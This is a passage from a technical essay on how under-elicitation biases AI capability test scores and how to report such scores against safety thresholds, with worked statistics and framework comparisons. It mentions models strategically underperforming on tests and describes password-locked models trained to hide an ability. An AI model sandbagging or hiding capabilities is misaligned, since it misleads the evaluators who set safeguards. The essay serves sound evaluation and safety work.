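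The number of attempts matters if the user can recognise a right answer, but how much it matters depends on whether the model fails at random or always on the same tasks. A model with a 62% chance of solving each task on each attempt would solve 94.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while a model that always solves the same 62% of tasks and never solves the others would stay at 62%.

Refusals usually count as failures. If a model scores 62% but refused 5% of the tasks, it solved 65% of those it attempted, and a user who gets around the refusals might see about the same rate on the whole test. Poor prompts and missing tools also lower scores, and some abilities appear only after fine-tuning. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* notes that models can also underperform strategically on a test.

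Some losses come from testers' mistakes. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), which compared different agent software, reviewed the runs that had gone unexpectedly badly and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks.

### How large the gaps are

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives another pair of scores for the same two setups. These are the gaps from all the comparisons so far:

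| Model | Test | Weaker setup | Stronger setup | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | ARC-AGI-3 | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | 7.9% | 44–52% | 36–44 |

At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra's run cost $17,332 with the stronger, adapted setup and $26,098 with the standard one, so any budget that allowed the weaker run would have allowed the stronger one. The gap between the scores also depends on other settings, such as reasoning effort. It was 36 points at maximum effort and 60 at medium effort, because lowering the effort reduced the model's score a lot with the standard setup and hardly at all with the adapted one. TNW reports that the model scored 96.7% with the adapted setup even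 with reasoning effort set to none.

METR found no clear gap between the time horizons it measured with its own programs and those it measured with AI companies' coding products. The time horizon is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR normally runs models in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results, and Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate several possible actions before each step. Because sceptics had suspected that the companies' products would do much better, METR ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. It then drew many random resamples of the data and counted how often each product outperformed METR's program. Claude Code did so in 50.7% of the resamples and Codex in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million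 tokens barely changed the result.

The gaps most likely differ because the large ones came from something close to a fault. The official ARC-AGI-3 setup didn't include a memory that OpenAI had trained its models to rely on, and the Qwen model was stuck in loops. METR, by contrast, compared four working programs. A tester who has already fixed the serious failures should probably expect a gap closer to METR's, although METR's result covers only two models and doesn't rule out a moderate gap.

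### Estimating the gap from paired tasks

Suppose that the test on which the AI model scores 62 has 400 tasks, and that these are a random sample of the kind of task the testers care about. The model solves 248 of them with the usual setup. With a better one, it solves 264, or 66%. To find the uncertainty of the 4-point gap, the testers should compare the two results task by task:

| | Solved with the better setup | Failed with the better setup |
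|---|---|---|
| Solved with the usual setup | 236 | 12 |
| Failed with the usual setup | 28 | 124 |

For each task, let d be +1 if only the better setup solved it, −1 if only the usual setup did, and 0 otherwise. If g tasks were gained, l were lost and there are n in total, the estimated gap is the mean of d,

(g − l)/n = (28 − 12)/400 = 0.04,

and its standard uncertainty is

√([(g + l)/n − ((g − l)/n)²]/n) = √((0.1 − 0.0016)/400) = 0.016,

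or 1.6 points. The gap is therefore 4 points, give or take 3.1 (k = 2).

Treating the two runs as separate samples would give a standard uncertainty of √((0.62 × 0.38 + 0.66 × 0.34)/400), or 3.4 points. The gap would then be 1.2 times this uncertainty instead of 2.6 times, and a significance test would not detect it. Pairing reduces the uncertainty because most tasks are either easy or hard with both setups, and these tasks add nothing to the scatter of d.

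The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but test designers often write families of similar tasks. If the 400 tasks come in 40 families of ten, and the values of d within a family have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. The standard uncertainty rises to 2.6 points, and the gap is no longer significant.

Testers also have to include every task when they measure the gap in scores, because the gap is almost zero by construction on tasks that both setups solved. They can still compare speed and token use on those tasks alone. For example, TNW reports that on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that GPT-6 Astra solved with both setups, the adapted one used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times as fast.

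In this example, adding the measured gap of 4 to the usual score of 62 just gives the better setup's score of 66. That score has a standard uncertainty of 2.4 points, based on 264 tasks solved out of 400. Combining the usual score's uncertainty of 2.4 points with the gap's 1.6 in quadrature would give 2.9, which is too high because both figures come from the same tasks and their errors partly cancel. A gap estimate is useful mainly when testers want to apply it to tasks or models on which they haven't run the better setup.

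### The best run is only a lower bound

Chemists have certified reference materials, but no one can certify the best score that an able user could get from a model. The testers know that a better setup gives 66, but a still better one might give 70. The shortfall is then the measured gap plus an unknown remainder that can't be negative:

shortfall = (better setup's score − usual score) + (best possible score − better setup's score).

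The paired tasks give an estimate and an uncertainty for the first bracket but no information about the second. Allowing for chance in the choice of tasks, the testers can be 95% confident that the shortfall is at least 4 − 1.645 × 1.6, or 1.4 points. The corresponding upper limit of 6.6 applies only to the gap between these two setups, so it can't serve as the upper limit on the whole shortfall, which a valid interval needs. With a score of 62, the only upper limit that follows from the test itself is the 38 points left on the scale, which is too loose to be useful.

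GPT-6.2 Astra's result is an exception because it reached 100%, which no setup can beat. The standard setup's shortfall on that test is therefore 29.7 points, and the remainder is zero. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, the shortfall could be anywhere from 25 to almost 87 points.

The remaining shortfall may still be large when further effort stops raising a score, because a plateau shows only that one kind of effort has stopped helping. With the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 54.8% and 59.3% at two intermediate levels and 62.7% at the maximum. Extrapolating from these figures would suggest a limit somewhere in the 60s, but changing the software gave a score of 98.6%. Similarly, METR's quadrupling of the token budget is good evidence that tokens weren't limiting Claude Code, but it doesn't show whether better prompts or fine-tuning would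 help.

A failed attempt at elicitation is weak evidence that a model's score has little room to rise. In an older study, METR (2024) measured how much extra work could improve agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, to inform a safety margin. OpenAI's further training had raised performance by 26 percentage points, according to PulseAugur's *METR measures post-training enhancements on GPT-4, finding significant capability gains*, while METR's changes to prompts and tools gave smaller gains that weren't statistically significant. Outside testers who tried only prompts and tools on the version before that training would have found almost none of those 26 points.

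*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* concludes that a developer should publish its capability score as a lower bound, along with the elicitation conditions. Even a lower bound can be set too high, because the best of many noisy scores is too high on average. If testers try ten equally good setups on the same 400 tasks, and any two differ by chance as much as the pair above, the highest-scoring setup will look about 1.7 points better than it really is. The testers would then report a gap of 5.7 points when the real one is 4. To avoid this, they can choose the setup on one set of tasks and measure the gap on another. This also prevents a setup full of hints about the test tasks from passing as good elicitation. The AI Security Institute's protocol warns against such leakage too.

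### Models with a hidden ability

Researchers can get something like a certified value by hiding an ability in a model themselves. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes language models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password. The score with the password is a known target, so researchers can judge an elicitation method that doesn't use the password by how much of the difference between the scores with and without it the method recovers.

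Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability, even when the demonstrations came from a narrower field than the test. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the quality of answers, reinforcement learning often recovered it too, though less reliably.

If an elicitation method fails on models trained to hide an ability, it can't support a claim that little ability remains hidden in other models. Success is weaker evidence, because a deliberately hidden ability may be easier to recover than a naturally hidden one, just as a substance a chemist adds to a sample may be easier to recover than the same substance already in it. The researchers acknowledge that their models, whose hidden ability was otherwise intact, differ from elicitation failures that might occur naturally. An ability that a model shows only with the right tools and a long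 memory may need much more than a few demonstrations. Even if a method recovers 90% of the deliberately hidden points, dividing the gap it finds in an ordinary model by 0.9 would still leave an unknown part of the shortfall uncorrected.

### Scores near 0 and 100%

The same improvement in elicitation produces different gaps at different points on the scale. Take tasks of ten steps, in which a single failed step ruins the task, and a better setup that halves the failure rate of each step:

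| Failure rate per step | Usual score | Score with the better setup | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, halved to 40% | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| 40%, halved to 20% | 0.6% | 10.7% | 10.1 |
| 10%, halved to 5% | 34.9% | 59.9% | 25.0 |
| 1%, halved to 0.5% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 4.7 |

A small gap at the bottom of the scale is weak evidence of good elicitation, because the model may be failing at so many steps that fixing some of them hardly changes the score. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, but that figure alone doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the model and how much to the software. Even a score of exactly zero doesn't show that the model would always fail with the setup used, because a model that solves 3% of such tasks in the long run has about a 5% chance of failing 100 in a row.

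A high score with the standard setup doesn't leave room for a large gap. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with that setup, according to Faisal, so its gap couldn't have exceeded 18.8 points. ARC Prize's table lists the model at 97.72%, evidently from another setup, which makes the gap 16.5 points. This is about a third of Gemini 4 Argon's gap, but most of the difference could come from Fable's higher starting score, so it doesn't show that Fable depends less on its software.

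The test can't measure improvement beyond 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 29.7 points therefore don't measure how much the standard setup would lower its score on harder games.

### Using a gap from another model or test

Running the best available setup for every model on every test is expensive, so testers would like to measure the gap once and reuse it. But the AI Security Institute describes current elicitation methods as "poorly transferable across models and tasks", and the measured gaps support this.

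Both the direction and the size of a correction can differ between models. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe. A correction for using ReAct based on GPT-5's results would therefore move Opus 4.5's result the wrong way. In Novaknown's example, GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the Qwen model's weights, which largely stopped the looping and raised the score from 7.9% to 48.1%. When it edited a small Google model that rarely loops, the score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. The 40-point gain reflects the harm that looping did to one model in one mode, so it doesn't apply even to the same Qwen model with thinking off, which already scored as well as the edited version.

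Chemists ask whether a bias is additive or proportional, and the same question arises when a gap measured on one set of tasks is applied to another. OpenAI measured GPT-5.6 Sol's gap on the public games, where the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model's official score, on a different set of tasks, was 7.8%. Adding 25 points to that score gives 33%, while multiplying it by 2.9 gives 22%. One pair of scores isn't enough to tell which estimate is closer.

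Adding the gap measured for one model to another model's score can give an impossible result. For example, adding GPT-6 Astra's gap of 37.2 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% gives 107.5%. Using odds (the score divided by its distance from 100%) avoids this problem, but the size of the correction still differs between models. The better setup multiplied the odds by about 4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10 for Claude Fable 5.2, 39 for Gemini 4 Argon and 42 for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort.

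The uncertainty of a borrowed gap has to include this variation. The four models with ARC-AGI-3 scores near 100% on the stronger setup have gaps of 37.2, 29.7, 47.7 and 16.5 points, with a mean of 32.8 and a standard deviation of 13.1. As with the recovery of pesticide from different vegetables, the standard deviation shouldn't be divided by √4, because a fifth model will have its own gap. Predicting that gap has a standard uncertainty of

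13.1 × √(1 + 1/4) = 14.7 points.

The prediction is based on only four models, so 95% coverage requires a factor of 3.18, which gives 33 ± 47 points. This interval is too wide to be useful, and it still understates the uncertainty because two of the four models are closely related OpenAI models.

Applying a score gap measured on an earlier model to a new one is more reasonable when testers know what caused the gap and can check that the cause is still present. For example, if the test setup lowers scores by cutting runs short, testers can count how many of the new model's runs hit the limit. If hardly any did, the old correction doesn't apply.

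Measuring the gap on the model being tested, using only some of the tasks, is usually better. Suppose the testers can run the better setup on only 100 of their 400 tasks, chosen at random, and that it solves 7 tasks the usual setup fails and fails 3 that the usual setup solves. The estimated gap is again 4 points, and adding it to the full-test score of 62 gives a corrected score of 66. Allowing for the overlap between the two sets of tasks, the corrected score has a standard uncertainty of 3.6 points. The better setup's score on the 100 tasks alone would have an uncertainty of 4.7 points, so including the 300 tasks run only with the usual setup reduces the uncertainty.

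## Reporting an under-elicited score against a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer has undertaken to add safeguards. Suppose a developer has set one at a score of 70 and wants to know whether the AI model that scored 62 is below it. As before, the combined standard uncertainty is 2.5 and the testers take the shortfall to be exactly 4 points. An obvious rule is to clear the model if the upper end of its 95% interval is below 70. The answer then depends on how the testers handled the shortfall:

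| Scheme | Upper end for a score of 62 | Cleared? | Highest measured score it clears | Chance of clearing a model whose true score is 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the bias | 67 | Yes | 65 | 34.5% |
| RSSU | 68.4 | Yes | 63.6 | 16.8% |
| Trimmed linear, 1.7u_c + \|δ\| | 70.25 | No | 61.75 | 4.5% |
| Correct the score | 71 | No | 61 | 2.3% |
| SUMU | 71 | No | 61 | 2.3% |
| Symmetric linear addition | 71 | No | 61 | 2.3% |
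| RSSu_c | 71.4 | No | 60.6 | 1.5% |

All seven rows use the same data, so a developer that chose the scheme after seeing the 62 could get whichever answer it wanted.

### Only misses above the interval matter

Clearing the model is a mistake only if its true score is 70 or more. The model is cleared only if the upper end of the interval is below 70, so when it is cleared by mistake, the whole interval lies below the true score. An interval entirely above the true score can at worst lead to unnecessary safeguards.

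The last column of the table is therefore the share of repetitions in which the true score is above the interval, as in the earlier comparison of the schemes. Total coverage is a poor guide here because symmetric linear addition has higher coverage than SUMU but clears the same models.

That column gives the worst cases, since a model further above the threshold is easier to recognise. If the true score is 72, the chance of clearing the model is 11.5% with the bias ignored, 3.9% with RSSU and 0.3% with SUMU.

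### How likely is the model to be below 70?

Failing to clear the model doesn't mean that it is above 70. With a corrected score of 66, the probability that the true score is below 70 is

Φ((70 − 66)/2.5) = Φ(1.6) = 94.5%,

if the testers had no prior opinion about the score. In its 2012 guide to conformity assessment, JCGM 106, JCGM calls this the conformance probability. Requiring the upper end of a k = 2 interval to be below 70 amounts to requiring a conformance probability of 97.7%. A developer content with 90% could clear this model.

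The calculation needs the corrected score. Using the uncorrected 62 gives a 99.9% probability that the true score is below 70. A reader who treats RSSU's ± 6.4 as two standard uncertainties around 62 gets 99.4%, which leaves a 0.6% chance of a true score above 70. The correct figure for that chance is 5.5%.

Bošnjaković, Karahodžić and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement models involving additive or multiplicative corrections*, calculated the probability that a vacuum gauge met its specification, which required accuracy to within 0.5%. At about 161 Pa, the probability was 72.4% when they corrected the reference pressure for a known bias, 73.4% when they included the correction in the uncertainty instead, and 87.7% when they left out both the correction and its uncertainty. They call the second practice poor, though common, and the third bad.

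Most of the jump to 87.7% comes from dropping the uncertainty, because the correction at that pressure was only 0.08 Pa, while its expanded uncertainty was 1 Pa. At about 980 Pa, the uncorrected figures were lower than the corrected one. The gauge has limits on both sides, so leaving out a correction can move a result towards a limit or away from it. Under-elicitation always moves a score away from the threshold, which makes the model look safer.

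### When the shortfall is larger than the estimate

The testers may have underestimated the shortfall. Suppose they still use 4 points in every formula, but the real shortfall is 6 or 8. SUMU's coverage then drops, and so does the protection that each scheme gives at the threshold:

| Real shortfall | SUMU's coverage | Wrongly cleared at 70: bias ignored | RSSU | SUMU | RSSu_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
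| 4 | 95.4% | 34.5% | 16.8% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 88.2% | 65.5% | 43.6% | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| 8 | 65.5% | 88.5% | 73.9% | 34.5% | 28.3% |

Symmetric linear addition and correcting the score give the same rates as SUMU. RSSu_c does slightly better, but only because its upper end happens to be 0.4 points higher. To keep the rate at or below 2.3%, the upper end must exceed the measured score by at least 5 points plus the real shortfall. RSSu_c meets this condition for shortfalls of up to 4.4 points, and SUMU for shortfalls of up to 4.

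No rule for enlarging the uncertainty can repair a biased estimate of the bias, because every rule takes that estimate as its input. The extreme case is a tester who tries a few new prompts, sees no improvement and puts the shortfall at zero. With δ = 0, all the schemes except the trimmed one give the same interval, 57 to 67, and clear the model. (The trimmed formula isn't meant for a bias of zero, where it would give an even narrower interval.)

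Averaging more runs makes wrong clearances more likely, just as it lowered coverage. Suppose the real shortfall is 6 and all of the 2.5 is scatter between runs. Testers using SUMU would then clear a model that is actually at the threshold 88.5% of the time if they averaged sixteen runs, compared with 11.5% for a single run.

Testers need either a better estimate of the shortfall or an upper limit on it, as in the worst-case intervals. With a limit of 8 points and k = 2, the upper end of the interval for a score of 62 is 75, so the model isn't cleared.

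### Guard bands

JCGM 106 distinguishes the tolerance limit, which applies to the true value and is 70 here, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The gap between them is the guard band, and its width depends on whether a false acceptance or a false rejection is worse.

With no guard band, the tester clears anything that measures below 70. JCGM calls this simple acceptance, or shared risk, because both parties bear the consequences of wrong decisions. For a result right at the limit, the decision has about a 50% chance of being wrong, even if the measurement is unbiased.

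Guarded acceptance sets the acceptance limit inside the tolerance limit, usually by the expanded uncertainty U. A model is then cleared only if its corrected score is 65 or lower, and the chance that a cleared model's true score is above 70 is at most 2.3%.

Guarded rejection moves the acceptance limit the other way. JCGM's example is a police radar with a relative standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only if the reading is about 107 km/h or higher.

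A developer could use both kinds of guard band for the AI model. It would declare the model below the threshold at a corrected score of 65 or less, above it at 75 or more, and undecided in between. The model here has a corrected score of 66, so it is undecided. How to treat an undecided model is a policy choice. Traffic law gives the driver the benefit of the doubt, but a developer trying to rule out a dangerous ability has more reason to add the safeguards.

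JCGM assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant known effect. If it hasn't, the bias reduces the guard band. A tester who ignores the 4-point shortfall and clears measured scores of up to 65 has a nominal guard band of 5 points. The real guard band is 1 point, because a measured 65 is a corrected 69. With RSSU, the real guard band is 2.4 points.

JCGM defines a decision rule as a documented rule for how to account for uncertainty when accepting or rejecting an item. "The score must be below 70" doesn't qualify, because it leaves out the uncertainty. An appendix to UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) explains why simple acceptance criteria can't define a valid decision rule on their own. JCGM also expects people to set the rule before measuring, which would stop a developer from switching to RSSU after seeing a score of 62.

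### Uncertainty and safety margins

An uncertainty describes what the testers know about the score, whereas a safety margin is a choice about how much risk to accept and may allow for factors unrelated to the measurement. For example, a developer that expects better tools to add 3 points to the model's score before the next test might require the upper end of the interval to be below 67 instead of 70, and so clear only measured scores of up to 58.

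The 12 points between that 58 and the threshold consist of 4 for the known shortfall, 5 for the expanded uncertainty and 3 for expected growth. If the developer publishes only "a 12-point margin", readers can't tell how the margin should change when the testers improve their setup. A setup that cuts the shortfall to 1 point should reduce the margin to 9, but it gives no reason to drop the 3 points for growth. Someone who thinks all 12 points are extra caution may also trim them, although 4 of them only correct the score for the known shortfall.

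### What the AI frameworks require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and gives developers a way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies to the most advanced models. Developers that sign it define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, and must include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to take account of

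- changes in the sources of risk, such as improvements in capability after the assessment,
- weaknesses of the assessment, such as under-elicitation or the past accuracy of similar assessments,
- the chance that safeguards fail.

Only the second item concerns measurement, so the Code's "safety margin" combines the different kinds of allowance in the 12-point example. Developers must describe their margins to the EU's AI Office and explain how they elicited the model, but the Code doesn't require a separate figure for each kind of allowance.

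The Code is stricter about elicitation itself. Testers must use state-of-the-art methods and at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. They also need enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that could make capability estimates too low. These requirements address a downward bias, but the Code doesn't require testers to state its size.

They also don't set a budget for elicitation, although they do set one for the attackers that a developer's security must withstand, who include teams of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A similar description of the people eliciting a model's capabilities would do much to define the measurand.

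The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 relies on arguments rather than test scores. One of its thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For models that pass this threshold, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that such harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It publishes its evidence and reasoning in regular Risk Reports.

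Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* relied more on a model's distance from a capability threshold. One version allowed deployment under the existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. The original had a "6x scaling buffer", a margin for the gains from scaling models up. In its record of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that it hadn't designed its evaluations in one area to establish this buffer and couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation methods, such as taking the best of several answers, although the company thought substantial under-elicitation was unlikely. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and the judgement had become more subjective than the company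 wanted.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI deploys a model that reaches High only after sufficiently reducing the risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, describes how the company's practices fit the EU Code and a Californian law. The UK AI Security Institute's protocol advises on how to run elicitation experiments, not on how to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

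Neither the EU Code nor the main text of Anthropic's current policy requires a signed estimate of the bias or a coverage level. This is partly excusable because it is hard to attach a coverage level to a claim like "could significantly help a chemistry student". But arguments about such claims rest partly on test scores, which can have both a signed bias estimate and a coverage level.

The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' practices with the Code and notes, for example, that Anthropic reported flexible token limits in its cybersecurity tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers can judge from such descriptions of method how hard the testers tried, but not how many points they may have missed.

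The Code refers to the past accuracy of similar assessments, which developers could measure as coverage, the share of upper limits that hold. A developer could publish an upper limit for every score and later count how many of those limits better-equipped testers exceeded. If testers exceeded 10 of 40 limits, coverage would be at most 75%, since they might later exceed some of the other 30.

### Would this flag too many models?

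A developer might object that few models would get clearance if testers added a shortfall and a guard band to every score. The table shows how often a model would fail to get clearance if the real shortfall were 4 points. The last column assumes that all the uncertainty is scatter between runs.

| True score | Bias ignored, one run | SUMU, one run | SUMU, average of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
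| 60 | under 0.1% | 2.3% | under 0.1% |
| 65 | 5.5% | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| 68 | 34.5% | 88.5% | 65.5% |
| 70 | 65.5% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The drawback affects models within about 10 points of the threshold and is considerable for a model with a true score of 65. Using four runs removes most of it without changing the chance of stopping a model at 70.

Any guard band causes some false alarms. In one of JCGM's examples, a factory inspects 100 resistors, of which 10 are out of tolerance. The inspectors reject 16, including 7 good ones, which reduces the share of bad resistors among those shipped from 10% to about 1%. The factory chose a guard band of only a quarter of U because throwing away good resistors costs money. A developer can make a similar trade by narrowing its guard band, as long as it does so openly and doesn't change the 4-point correction.

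A flagged result can also be followed up. JCGM describes a screening test for nandrolone, a steroid banned as a growth promoter in farm animals, in which a suspicious result leads to a second, confirmatory test. The equivalent for the AI model is to run the better setup on the whole test, which replaces the estimated correction with a measurement.

When models are improving quickly, a margin mostly changes when a model is flagged. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. At that rate, a 9-point gain takes about two and a half weeks. By then, OpenAI had begun planning as though each new model could reach its High level in cybersecurity, so a margin could hardly have flagged any models that the company wasn't already planning for.

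The objection is stronger when nobody can put a useful limit on the shortfall. Some of the gaps on ARC-AGI-3 were close to 50 points. If a developer allowed for a gap of that size on a test with a threshold of 70, it could conclude that a model was below the threshold only if the model scored below about 17. This is a limitation of the test rather than the margin, because the test can't show that a stronger model is below the threshold. For a stronger model, the developer needs other evidence or has to add the safeguards.

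### A report for the model that scored 62

Phillips and colleagues' complete statement of a result needs only a few additions to serve for a capability threshold. For the running example, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measurand | Best score that a professional software engineer could get in two weeks with $20,000 of model use and no fine-tuning |
| Measured score | 62, with the usual setup |
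| Bias | −4 points, from running this model with the usual setup and a better one on separate tasks of the same kind |
| Combined standard uncertainty | 2.5 points, treating the bias as exact |
| Interval (k = 2) | 62 (+9, −1), or 61 to 71; the limits already include the 4 points |
| Coverage | 95% if the shortfall is 4 points, 88% if it is 6, 65% if it is 8 |
| Decision rule, set before the test | Clear the model only if the upper end is below 70 |
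| Allowance for later improvement | None |
| Decision | Not shown to be below 70; the safeguards apply until a further test clears the model |
| Reasons to retest | New tools, a larger budget or a better setup |

A reader who disagrees with an entry can redo the calculation. For example, a shortfall of 6 points gives an interval from 63 to 73. A reader who cares about a threshold of 75 can see that the model is below it. The last row matters because the shortfall can grow as users find better ways to run the model. The EU Code similarly requires developers to update their reports when new tools, more computing power or better test methods undermine the original justification.

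The weakest assumption here is that the bias is known exactly. If the 4-point estimate has a standard uncertainty of 1.6, as in the comparison on 400 paired tasks, and comes from tasks separate from those used for the score, the combined standard uncertainty is √(2.5² + 1.6²) = 3.0 points. The limits become +9.9 and −1.9, and the interval runs from 60.1 to 71.9. This interval still doesn't account for any points that an even better setup would have added.
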